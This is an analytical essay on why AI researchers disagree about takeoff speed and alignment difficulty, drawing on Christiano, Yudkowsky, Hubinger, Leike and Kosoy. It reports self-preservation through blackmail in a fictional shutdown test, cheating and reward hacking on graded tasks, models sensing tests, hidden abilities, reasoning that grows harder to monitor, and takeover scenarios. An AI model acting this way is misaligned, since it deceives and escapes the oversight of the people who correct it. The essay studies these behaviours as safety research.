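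METR's tests of separate tasks also show rapid change. They measure a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. At the start of the year, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. On 20 November, METR estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the doubling time was about 3.6 months. That is still about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not yet come.

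Christiano has substantially changed his mind about the speed of AI progress. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that things have moved "way faster than I anticipated" and that this is the most obvious way he has been wrong. Christiano says METR's report and AI's recent performance on research problems in mathematics and computer science greatly changed his view. He said in his lectures that he now expects much faster gains within a year or two. This is a much larger change than the one he had promised to make if he lost the Olympiad bet, but he attributes it to newer evidence.

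Christiano has not conceded that takeoff will be abrupt, and so far events resemble his account in one important way. In 2021 he predicted that mediocre AI would become extremely valuable for speeding up AI research years before a superintelligence existed. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly helps people with research and seldom does it independently, which is roughly what he described. Yudkowsky contrasted his own expectations with a world where someone turns up a dial by 50% and everything happens 50% faster, and a laboratory that makes progress at twice its former speed looks a lot like that world.

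But Yudkowsky had also said that progress might start slowly, with people still driving it, before it accelerated on its own, so the present evidence fits his view too. Since he gave no probability for a period of AI-assisted research, nobody can calculate how much such a period should count against his forecast. Christiano's prediction that the decisive systems would come from a crowded, well-funded field also looks right so far. This too does little to distinguish their views, because by late 2021 Yudkowsky no longer thought a breakthrough by a small team was the most likely course.

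Other forecasters disagree about where these trends lead. The AI Futures Project, best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid takeoff, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the forecasters involved now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down a lot. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is the estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research.

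Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts rely too much on tidy benchmark tasks. In data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI, the work is messier and the tasks are much shorter. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% reliability inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied. Both sides could be reading their data correctly, because a model can improve very quickly at tasks with checkable answers and more slowly at the rest of a researcher's job. Takeoff would then depend heavily on which kind of task limits AI research.

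Some current forecasts would make better bets than the Olympiad did. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects full automation to take until about 2040. Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that makes AI more competent than any human expert, and Erdil gave about 20%. This question is about takeoff itself, and if Kokotajlo's number is taken as 50% and is right, the outcome would give about 0.32 bits of evidence on average, more than six times as much as the Olympiad bet.

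Scoring such forecasts will take care. Mowshowitz warns in *AI #194* that if 2027 passes without upheaval, some people will say this discredits everyone who thought upheaval was possible. Suppose a forecaster gave 50% to AI beating the top experts before 2028, a sceptic gave 10%, and it doesn't happen. The sceptic outscores the forecaster by log₂(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.85 bits. That is slightly less than Christiano lost on the Olympiad bet, and few people would say that loss discredited him.

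The main claims about takeoff remain unresolved. Nobody knows whether the time AI would need to improve itself without help is falling steadily, or whether AI will go suddenly from being unable to do this to doing it very quickly. World output is growing far more slowly than the 19% a year needed for Christiano's four-year doubling. This is a growing problem for his forecast, because he now thinks superintelligence could exist within a year. If it did, and the economy then doubled within a year or so, there would probably not have been time for the slower doubling to come first. Christiano could then have been right that AI would speed up research gradually, and Yudkowsky right that there would be little warning in the world economy.

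## The dispute over how hard alignment is, taken question by question

Christiano and Yudkowsky may each be right about a different part of takeoff, and the same could be true of how hard alignment is. If senior researchers disagree because they are expert in different parts of the question, they should agree on the parts they both know well and disagree widely when they put the parts together.

### Christiano's list, sorted by kind of knowledge

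Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky's 2022 list *AGI Ruin* suits this test because it breaks the dispute into 46 separate points. The table sorts them by the main kind of knowledge needed to judge them. A few points could go in more than one row, so the counts are approximate.

| Subject | Points Christiano accepts | Points he rejects |
|---|---|---|
| How AI systems learn and what they will be able to do | 8 | 16 |
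| How research progresses and what it needs | 5 | 9 |
| How governments, companies and the public will respond | 6 | 2 |

Several of the points about AI systems on which Christiano and Yudkowsky agree are close to work both have done. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepts that there is probably no reward signal that people would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to pursue as hard as it could. He also accepts that training an AI to earn a reward does not generally make it want the reward. An AI with quite different motives might still perform well in training because doing so protects its influence over the world.

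They disagree much more about how such systems will develop. Yudkowsky often imagines an AI that hides its abilities until it is ready to act. Christiano answers that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, so training would weed out a system that held back. Yudkowsky also compares training to natural selection, while Christiano prefers to compare it to animal breeding, since developers can choose what to select for. Christiano thinks humans bred for friendliness would probably be friendly across the range of behaviour seen today, though they might not stay friendly far outside it.

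If expertise is specific to sub-questions, Christiano's views on these points deserve more weight, because he helped invent one of the main methods for training language models. But his advantage is smaller on the several points that concern systems nobody has trained.

On research, Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first try that really matters, but accuses him of conflating this with the claim that they can learn nothing from experiments before then, which Christiano rejects. He also thinks Yudkowsky reads too much into MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. He thinks MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve, so its failure at this one is weak evidence about how hard the problem is. To argue that Yudkowsky misjudges how science works, Christiano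 cites Yudkowsky's wrong prediction that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson, and his view that real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry. Two examples are limited evidence, and neither man is a historian of science, although Christiano has much more experience of successful research.

The political points fit the explanation worst. Christiano and Yudkowsky agree on most of them, although neither had special training in politics in 2022. Both expected the world to respond badly to the danger and thought an agreement not to build powerful AI would be very hard to reach. In 2019 Christiano had given even odds that humanity would rise to such a challenge, and the COVID pandemic lowered his confidence. The two probably agree because they share an outlook and watched the same events.

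Their main political disagreement fits better. As Christiano understood him, Yudkowsky thought an AI developer had a more realistic chance of restricting dangerous computing by gaining overwhelming power than by influencing policy. Christiano wrote that someone who knew much more about government than he did might be justified in such confidence, but that Yudkowsky did not seem to know that much. Christiano has since spent two years in government and should now be a better judge of the question.

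### Whether other people found the same faults

Many researchers sided with Christiano, but mostly after reading him. When a commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* suggested that hardly anyone else had shared Christiano's predictions, another replied that several people had, including themselves, but admitted that they would not have thought of all his arguments on their own. Shah's agreement with Christiano on almost every point is not fully independent either.

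A mathematics graduate student who was moving into alignment provided better evidence. The student had privately written a list of objections to Yudkowsky before Christiano published his, and eleven objections appeared on both lists. For example, the student and Christiano both thought that Yudkowsky played down what people could learn from trial and error, that he reasoned loosely about how AI behaves in unfamiliar situations, and that AI systems would probably try to deceive people before they were any good at it. Unlike Christiano and Yudkowsky, the student expected some alignment failures to delay commercial products, since nobody could sell a system for running the power grid if it kept doing unsafe things.

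When two people find the same faults without consulting each other, the faults are more likely to be real. The student was also new to the field, so finding them didn't require ten years of experience. But the two lists weren't fully independent. Both people were responding to the same document, which makes overlap more likely, and the student had probably absorbed some of Christiano's earlier ideas. What people read does affect their views. Another junior researcher admitted to a bias towards Yudkowsky that came partly from having read more of his writing than anyone else's.

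The eleven shared objections show only that two people thought Yudkowsky's arguments were too weak to justify his level of confidence. The two could agree on that even if one put the risk of catastrophe at 5% and the other at 80%.

The student had kept the list private partly for fear of looking like a self-important newcomer. Other commenters said that people who disagreed with Yudkowsky on the forum got a rougher reception than those who agreed. If juniors wait for a senior researcher to speak first, some of the apparent deference to Christiano was independent agreement, and nobody can tell how much.

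### Eight colleagues with the same specialty

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* gives the 2022 opinions of eight alignment researchers at one company on each of Yudkowsky's 43 points. They worked together, and some cited Christiano's reply in their comments, so they weren't independent judges and should have found it easier to agree.

They agreed most on nine points, including that AI will not stop at human ability, that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could easily take over, and that training an AI towards a goal does not reliably give it that goal. They mostly rejected four others, including Yudkowsky's claim that survival requires a "pivotal act", a single step that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI.

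They disagreed on another sixteen points, nine of which were technical questions in their own field. One was whether anyone has a general way to give an AI particular inner properties or check that it has them. Some agreed with Yudkowsky that nobody does, while two mostly disagreed because they thought interpretability could help. They also disagreed about whether advanced AI will think in ways utterly alien to people. One researcher thought it would if it were intelligent enough, while another expected it to arrive at much the same concepts as humans.

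These researchers disagreed despite sharing a specialty, which is evidence against the idea that the disagreement comes from different specialties. They often accepted an argument as stated but disagreed about how much it added to the risk, and the survey's organisers concluded that they should have asked for a separate score on each. Someone who counts only accepted arguments will therefore overestimate how much such researchers agree about the danger.

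### The 2025 book and a reply

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares put their case to the public in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply by someone who also considers an AI takeover plausible, summarizes the book's core argument as follows. Developers can train AI only on tasks they can grade, in situations where it cannot cause a disaster. The AI then becomes far more intelligent and gains new options, such as replacing people with puppets that praise it for being helpful. No reward could have taught it to reject an option it did not have in training. Most things an AI might end up doing are incompatible with human survival, so people should expect to die.

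According to the reply, developers could make that leap in steps. They could start with an AI that reliably follows instructions on research tasks that would take a person a year, then have it build a successor that people can trust with two-year tasks, and so on. Each system would oversee one only slightly more capable than itself. It could also have advantages over its successor, such as access to answers it kept out of the successor's training. Researchers themselves would need to make only the first system trustworthy.

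Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated this, arguing in the book that a human-level AI could not solve alignment and that an AI smart enough to solve it would be too dangerous to trust. The reply disagrees about how smart the AI would have to be, and suggests that thousands of copies of a system able to do a year's research might be enough.

Critics in the comments thought this assumed what it set out to prove. One pointed out that Anthropic's Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks, where cheating is fairly easy to catch. It's much harder to check whether a change to an AI will make its successor more obedient. Another recalled an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was holding a ball, because the people grading it couldn't see the difference. An AI might similarly learn to produce alignment plans that only look sound.

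One critic also defended the book's confidence. Someone asked for the last digit of 139! (the product of every whole number from 1 to 139) might think every digit equally likely until they notice that the product includes 10, so it must end in 0. The critic thought Yudkowsky had found reasoning about AI that is similarly hard to doubt once seen. But nearly everyone who sees the proof about 139! accepts it at once. Christiano and the DeepMind researchers studied Yudkowsky's arguments closely, accepted many of the steps, and still did not find the conclusion close to certain.

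According to the reply, the book's arguments fit any probability of takeover between 10% and 90%. That seems right for the arguments it discusses. A plausible route to success makes near-certainty of failure look unjustified, but the reply offers little evidence of how likely the route is to work. Judging that requires knowing how capable an AI must be to solve alignment and whether people could trust an AI that capable. Experience with machine learning helps with these questions, but nobody has yet seen an AI solve alignment.

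### Where Hubinger and Leike agree

Hubinger and Leike agree about much more than the titles of their essays suggest.

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike writes that he was worried in early 2025 because companies were making much heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, and the new models often cheated and lied. He wrote an internal memo about it, which he now says "didn't age well". Anthropic's best measure of alignment uses one AI to put the model being tested in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it can avoid only by harming people. Another AI then judges the model's behaviour. Anthropic's models improved greatly on this measure between May and November 2025. Leike calls the measure very imperfect, partly because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, though he thinks this explains only a small part of the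 improvement.

Hubinger also thinks highly of current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he divides the remaining difficulty into two problems. The first is overseeing a system smarter than its overseers, which he thinks researchers have not really faced yet. The second is making sure that a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it also behaves well where nobody can check. Researchers have faced this second problem only in an easy form, because the models that misbehaved usually wrote down their bad intentions in their reasoning.

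Leike agrees about which part is unsolved. He says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what models produce. Once they no longer can, he expects alignment work to feel like improving a score on a test they cannot see and do not fully trust. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that many methods start to break down once models are far beyond human ability. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) gives a similar overall picture, in which more capable models are also better aligned, but alignment is not improving fast enough to match the rising stakes.

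People who work closely with present models largely agree about them, as the sub-question explanation predicts. But Hubinger and Leike disagree about the next step. Leike's plan is to build a trustworthy human-level AI researcher, and he thinks people then won't have to align superintelligence themselves. Hubinger calls handing the hard problems to AI a very good plan but does not want to rely on it. Making that AI trustworthy might require solving some of the hard problems first, and the AI might not have time to solve the rest. Both researchers have the relevant specialty, so specialty can't explain why Leike is more comfortable with the plan.

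A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* disputed even the point that Hubinger and Leike share. The commenter thought present models already provide evidence about the hard part, because they resemble people more than the ruthless optimisers that pessimists before 2020 expected. How much this should reassure anyone depends heavily on their starting assumptions.

### Olah's scale of difficulty

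Hubinger describes his position using a scale of difficulty by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic. Its steps, from easiest to hardest, are trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, P versus NP (a famously hard question in computer science), and impossible. Hubinger thinks alignment would be near the easy end if researchers only had to remove bad behaviour they can detect. He still considers it quite possible that alignment is as hard as the Apollo programme, and is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP.

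*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 post, puts numbers on the scale using rough estimates that its author got from AI models.

| Problem | Estimated work, in person-years |
|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe | 15,000–30,000, over about 200 years |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million, over 69 years |
| P versus NP | 3,000–6,000 so far |
| AI safety | 3,600–27,000 so far |

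Up to Apollo, the scale mostly measures how much work a problem takes. Beyond that, it measures how much the problem depends on a new idea, which is why P versus NP ranks above Apollo although far fewer people have worked on it. Two researchers can therefore agree on how much work remains but choose different steps on the scale, because one thinks ordinary research will be enough and the other thinks alignment depends on a discovery that hardly anyone is looking for.

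The post's author guesses that the work is 10% to 20% done. If about 10,000 person-years have gone into it and the rest goes at the same rate, the total would be 50,000 to 100,000 person-years. That is a few times more than steam-engine safety took, but at most 3% of the work behind Apollo. The guess about how much is done matters more than the count of person-years, and there is no agreed way to make it. Researchers cannot yet count failures by superintelligent AI the way an engineer in 1880 could count exploding boilers.

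### How small differences multiply

Researchers can agree about every part of a question and still disagree widely about the whole. Suppose that a good outcome requires four things:

- AI systems keep behaving well in situations where nobody tested them.
- People, or AI systems they trust, can check the work of AI smarter than people.
- Progress is slow enough for researchers to fix failures as they find them.
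- Companies actually use the methods that work.

Suppose too that the four are independent. One researcher gives each a probability of 0.9 and another gives each 0.6. Their estimates of success are:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13

Both researchers think each condition will probably hold, so they would agree on all four questions in a yes-or-no survey. Yet one expects success and the other expects failure. A difference of 0.3 on a single question is not large when nobody can test the answer.

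How the probabilities combine matters as much as their values. Christiano points out that hopes for alignment can be alternatives, any one of which might be enough. Suppose there are four independent methods, each with a 0.6 chance of failing. The chance that all four fail is again about 13%, but this time that is the risk of disaster, and the chance of success is 87%. Much of the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano is about whether survival requires many things to go right or only some of many attempts to work.

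Real conditions are not independent, which can also change the answer a lot. If the four conditions in the first example always held or failed together, the second researcher's estimate would be 60% instead of 13%. They might be closely linked if, for example, slow progress gave people time to check AI's work and companies time to adopt better methods.

The plan to have each AI build a slightly better one also depends on every step working. If each step works 99% of the time, all ten steps will work about 90% of the time. At 90% per step, that falls to about 35%. According to the reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, later steps should become safer because partly aligned AI would build better-aligned AI. If small faults build up instead, the later steps will be the most dangerous.

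Hubinger's own numbers show how little one answer may change the whole. At the start of 2024 he described three ways in which models might develop bad goals, and gave the chance that each would be a catastrophic problem:

- Training on text alone might produce them (5–10%).
- Reinforcement learning might bring out a bad character that the model had learned to imitate (10–15%).
- Heavy training on long real-world tasks might reward seeking power (20–25%).

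If these are independent, the chance of at least one is between 32% and 43%. By November 2025, experience had persuaded him to lower the first to 1–5%. With the other two unchanged, the total falls to between 29% and 39%. Researchers had largely answered one of his three questions, and the answer was reassuring, but the total changed little because most of his worry had always been about long real-world tasks.

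### Researchers who changed their minds

Some researchers have changed their views much more. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. According to Transformer, this estimate assumes no further progress on alignment. He had found current models better aligned than he expected, and was hopeful about using trusted AI to oversee more capable AI.

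Dalrymple's move from 45% to 6.5% cut his estimated odds of extinction by a factor of about 12. To justify that from evidence alone, he would have needed to see evidence about 12 times as likely if humanity survives AI as if it does not. Hubinger, who works with such models every day, became noticeably less worried about only one of his three dangers.

Others, including Christiano, became more worried during 2026. In April, a commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reported that Christiano now gave only a 40% chance to his own forecast of a four-year economic doubling. Another commenter thought Anthropic's reports gave less assurance about each new model than about the one before, because models were getting better at hiding problems and the tests were not keeping up.

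These changes are less contradictory than they look, because Dalrymple was reassured by how models behave, while much of Christiano's alarm seems to come from how fast they are improving. *Have we already lost?*, a series of essays from April 2026, makes the same division. It includes among its reasons for optimism that practical alignment methods had kept working for longer than some people expected, and among its reasons for doom that AI was progressing quickly and that even Anthropic had loosened its safety policy. A person could accept all of these observations and become more or less worried depending on how much weight they gave to each.

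### A question without specialists

The idea that researchers are expert in different sub-questions explains Hubinger and Leike's agreement about present models and some of Christiano's complaints that Yudkowsky is too confident about subjects he has not worked in. It also explains why two well-informed people can change their views in opposite directions within a year.

A lack of relevant training does not explain why eight DeepMind colleagues disagreed about technical questions in their field, or why Hubinger and Leike differ over how far to rely on AI to finish the work, since all of them had that training. Kosoy's *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* treats the dispute as part of a wider debate in the field. A division between whole outlooks would produce disagreements like these even among people with the same specialty.

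The overall estimate is harder still, because nobody specialises in it. Someone could take the probability for each condition from the person who knows most about it, but would still have to decide which conditions are necessary, which are alternatives, and how much they depend on each other. With four conditions at 0.6 each, those decisions alone moved the chance of success between 13% and 60%. An insurer learns how such risks combine from data on which of thousands of houses burned. Alignment researchers have no comparable cases, and they don't get them by studying one condition for twenty years.

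## The dispute over work on present-day models and what counts as progress

Two alignment researchers can accept the same experimental results and still disagree about whether they show progress. One concludes that the problem is shrinking because the model misbehaves less than last year's. The other expects the training to fail on a stronger system unless someone can explain why it worked. These different standards could explain why people with the same specialty disagree, and they were already causing arguments in 2013.

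### The 2013 conversation

That October, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, met three people who doubted their strategy. Holden Karnofsky helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, Jacob Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics.

Much of the transcript Open Philanthropy published is about what would justify trusting an AI. Steinhardt thought statistical methods could make a system very robust. Yudkowsky trusted a statistical guarantee only under the conditions it covered. If 1,000 random draws from a barrel all turn out well, the next one very probably will too. But a superintelligent AI would have options that no earlier version had, so its behaviour would not be another draw from the same barrel. He imagined an AI whose goal is to produce smiles, and which makes people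 happy because it has no other way to produce them. Once it can produce smiles directly, it covers the world in smiling faces, and 10,000 successful trials before that point would not have revealed the fault.

Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible. The world changes all the time, so they expected an AI that coped so badly with change to break down before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky answered that contact with reality corrects mistaken beliefs but not mistaken goals. An AI that thinks things fall upwards will soon fail at whatever it tries, but it could pursue the wrong goal very competently if its beliefs were accurate.

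The two sides also treated proposals differently. The visitors improvised designs, such as an AI that only recommends plans and shows what it expects to happen, to argue that safer designs might exist. Yudkowsky tried to break each one, and thought that anyone who patched faults one at a time would keep finding more. Karnofsky agreed that some of the deep problems needed solving, but expected this to be easier once researchers had a more advanced AI to "poke". According to the summary that MIRI (2014) published, Yudkowsky also complained that novices never asked what could go wrong with their ideas. Steinhardt and Karnofsky replied that attacking one's own ideas is not necessarily an integral part of research.

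The participants had trouble even describing the dispute. Steinhardt drafted the summary, but Yudkowsky thought it expressed several of his views poorly, and in the end each kept his own wording. The participants dropped a couple of other points because they could not agree on the wording.

### Each side's case against the other

Ten years later, Kosoy's review described much the same division. One camp, which she called "Prosers" after prosaic alignment, reproduces problems in the laboratory and improves its designs step by step. She called the other camp "Poets" because they want to solve problems on paper before the problems appear in real systems. Christiano is her main example of a Proser, and she counts herself among the Poets. She also put Yudkowsky there, but he objected because he expects theory to fail too. Kosoy says almost nobody is a purist, and Christiano has done a good deal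 of theoretical work himself.

Kosoy's main objection to the empirical approach is that nobody understands how deep learning generalises, or why a network trained on some examples behaves as it does on new ones. Experiments are most useful when a theory tells researchers how far they can extend the results. Without one, a safety method could pass every test and then fail in a new situation because of a difference nobody knew was important. Kosoy agrees that researchers will learn more about generalisation as they build stronger systems, but she doubts they will learn enough in time. She also thinks ignorance should make people more worried. If engineers overlook something important about a rocket, it is much more likely to explode than to use less fuel than expected.

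She also criticises Christiano's plan to supervise a very capable AI by splitting its work into small steps and having people check each one. Mathematicians can check a formal proof this way. Kosoy thinks most reasoning is different, because following a complicated argument can require learning a new way of thinking about the subject, and nobody can learn that from one small piece. She sees the same mistake in much of MIRI's own research, which also took formal proof as its model of reasoning.

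The empirical camp complains that without real systems to study, theorists can spend years on problems that nobody turns out to have. The 2013 conversation gives this some support. Yudkowsky expected builders to need something like theorem-proving at the core of an AI that rewrites itself, and said in passing that neural networks had "lost". Steinhardt told him they were the hottest thing around. Companies have since built nearly all their leading systems from neural networks. A theorist can reply that good theory should apply to any learning system, but theorists then have to draw conclusions from it about the systems that companies build.

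### Why the other side's reasoning seems strange

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on the safety of brain-like AI, suggested in late 2025 that the two sides picture different kinds of mind. He argued that people have an innate drive that makes approval feel good, even when they only imagine it. This drive helps explain why most people take pride in being helpful and feel uneasy about treating others as tools. Researchers who think alignment is hard usually imagine an AI that lacks this drive and does whatever serves its goals. To most people, that sounds like a rare and disturbed person. These researchers think everyone else is projecting a peculiarity of human brains onto machines.

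Language models complicate the argument because they learn from human writing. Some of Anthropic's alignment training consists of stories in which an AI sets healthy boundaries, handles self-criticism well and stays calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories reduced misbehaviour in tests by a factor of 1.3 to 3, although someone who pictures AI as purely pursuing goals would probably find the method bizarre. Anthropic's researchers are unsure whether the psychological themes were responsible or whether any stories about kind AI would have worked.

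Byrnes worries mainly about future kinds of AI, so this success does not refute him. Another essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, suggests that the question may matter less than it seems. It acknowledges that strange motives would make an AI's behaviour harder to predict, but presents it as somewhat reassuring that current systems handle unfamiliar situations well, even if they do so because of a messy set of alien drives.

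### Which results both camps accept

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that rival schools often can't settle a dispute by pointing to results, because they disagree about which problems a good theory has to solve. Some eighteenth-century chemists, for example, believed that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston. Their theory explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Lavoisier's oxygen theory explained burning far better, but for a long time it couldn't explain the resemblance among metals. A chemist who cared most about metals could reasonably have thought the new theory was a step backwards.

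Alignment researchers have a similar disagreement about how much safety to demand. Yudkowsky wants the standard used in computer security, where a system that resists 99 attacks out of 100 is not secure because an attacker needs only one weakness. *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* summarises a reply by another researcher, Quintin Pope, who points out that most fields, including child-rearing, manage without this standard. If training cuts a model's misbehaviour from 20% to 1%, Pope can call that a big improvement, while Yudkowsky can answer that a superintelligence would find the remaining 1%.

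Some work counts as progress for only one camp. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* states that nobody can claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it. By that standard, one of Kosoy's theorems about ideal learning agents is not progress until someone uses it to change how a model behaves. Kosoy could object that the measurements need a theory too, and OpenAI admits that its tests are only proxies. In one study, researchers were surprised to find that models that often reasoned about how they were being assessed respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to behave better in real use.

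But the camps do accept some of the same results. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure computer code, and it became immoral in general, praising Hitler and recommending theft. They called this emergent misalignment. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Yudkowsky, the best-known critic of experiments on existing models, was among those who speculated that the result was good news. Pessimists had feared that training an AI on particular examples would make it behave well only in similar cases. The result raised the possibility that a little good training might make a model good in general, just as a little bad training had made this one bad.

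Interpretability is a weaker example. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one language model have a single main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative signals separately. In *I Can See Everything*, Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee thought the finding could start to turn alignment into a "normal science", Kuhn's term for research by people who share standards. Mowshowitz thinks Yudkowsky became slightly less pessimistic. Reactions differed most between OpenAI staff outside interpretability, who were ecstatic, and interpretability specialists, who thought the work was fine. This fits the explanation based on separate sub-questions better than Kuhn's, because the people who knew the subject best were the least excited.

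Kuhn later wrote that scientists share some standards, such as accuracy, simplicity and breadth, but weigh them differently. That describes alignment researchers better than saying they have no common ground. Both camps want methods that work in new situations, but they disagree about how much a successful test shows when nobody can explain why it succeeded.

### How far alignment training carries over

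Anthropic has tested this directly. In 2025 it found that Claude would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, out of this and similar behaviour. Training text is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the test scenarios |
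|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last result is the most surprising, because in the training examples the AI only advised a person who faced a dilemma, while in the test the AI faced the dilemma itself and had to act. The training still worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the test mostly improved the test score, which Kutasov and colleagues consider risky because the test then stops detecting a problem that largely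 remains.

An empirical researcher can point out that this result came from experiments, not from a theory. The team tried many versions of the training data, found a kind that generalized, and applied the methods to later models. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored 0% on the original blackmail test. But Kutasov and colleagues admit that they don't fully understand why several of their methods work and lack systematic evidence about how the methods will do on more capable models. Kosoy had named both gaps in 2023. By her standard, the missing explanation is the part of the result that matters most for superintelligence, while the Anthropic team treats it as a subject for further research. Leike and Hubinger both co-authored the study, although they disagree about how hard the remaining problem is.

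Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, gave a less encouraging account in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This doesn't contradict the May study, which had also found that the most obvious kind of training generalises badly. Together, the two documents suggest that some alignment training generalises and much of it doesn't. An optimist will notice that researchers can learn which training generalises, but a pessimist will point out that they do so by testing afterwards, which may not be possible with a superintelligence.

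Lindsey also reports that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which should worry both camps because researchers often catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring written reasoning is therefore becoming less reliable as models get stronger, which is what Yudkowsky and Kosoy warned would happen to methods that worked on weaker models.

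Lindsey's team, whose main aim had been to fully understand how neural networks work, responded by concentrating on work that should help within 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier, and explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it would judge its progress by empirical results. Someone who thinks safety depends on a full understanding would say both teams have put off the most important work, while the teams think they have chosen work whose success they can check.

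People can also read opposite results as good news. In August 2026, Anthropic researchers led by Richard Qi trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated readily on graded tasks, but elsewhere it behaved as well as the ordinary model unless the researchers told it that it would be graded. Bad behaviour had spread in Evans's experiment but was mostly confined to graded tasks in this one. Astral Codex Ten calls both findings potentially great news.

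Probability theory limits how often this can happen. Suppose someone gives alignment a 50% chance of being easy, and thinks bad behaviour is as likely to spread as to stay contained. If learning that it spreads would raise their estimate to 60%, learning that it stays contained must lower it to 40%, because the two must average 50%. The experiments used different training, so each could still be reassuring about a different danger. But a pessimist could as easily conclude from Evans that a little bad training can ruin a model, and from Qi that good behaviour in ordinary conversation reveals little about how a model behaves when it is graded. The same rule applies to pessimists. Many people became more worried in 2023 when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, behaved erratically. As one critic has argued, they should have become somewhat less worried when later assistants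 did not.

### Seniority within a school and between schools

Experience could improve researchers' judgment within their own school without helping them choose between schools. An experimenter may learn to guess which training data will work, and a theorist which theorems are true, but neither skill shows whether datasets or theorems will do more to make a superintelligence safe. Experience may even make that question harder to judge fairly, since many senior researchers have spent years among colleagues who share their standards. If this is right, senior researchers should agree more about proposals from their own school than about those from the other, though nobody seems to have tested this.

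A school's predictions can still fail, and a reader can check them without accepting the school's standards. The participants in the 2013 conversation disagreed about several things that have since become clearer.

| Question in 2013 | Yudkowsky | His visitors | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone build a system that understands English and answers questions? | Really hard | Relatively plausible (Steinhardt and Amodei) | Millions of people were using such systems within ten years |
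| Will people work on giving AI goals that are hard to write down? | Probably nobody, even in 30 years | Yes, because they will want AI to do complicated things (Steinhardt) | By 2017 Christiano, Leike, Amodei and others were training AI on human preferences |
| How hard will it be to see what goes on inside such a system? | Hard at first, partly possible later | Not too hard (Steinhardt and Amodei) | Researchers still have only a partial view |
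| Will AI below human level do much to build later AI? | Expected AI to help build powerful AI | No huge effect (Steinhardt) | AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic |

The visitors did better on the first two questions and Yudkowsky on the last two. Four questions are too few to rank anyone, and some of the answers are debatable. For example, Yudkowsky was thinking of a question-answering system with no goals, but today's chatbots often pursue goals on their users' behalf. Still, he had been working on the subject for more than a decade, whereas Steinhardt was still a student and Amodei worked in another field. If experience had given him much better judgment about where AI was going, he should probably have done better on more of these questions.

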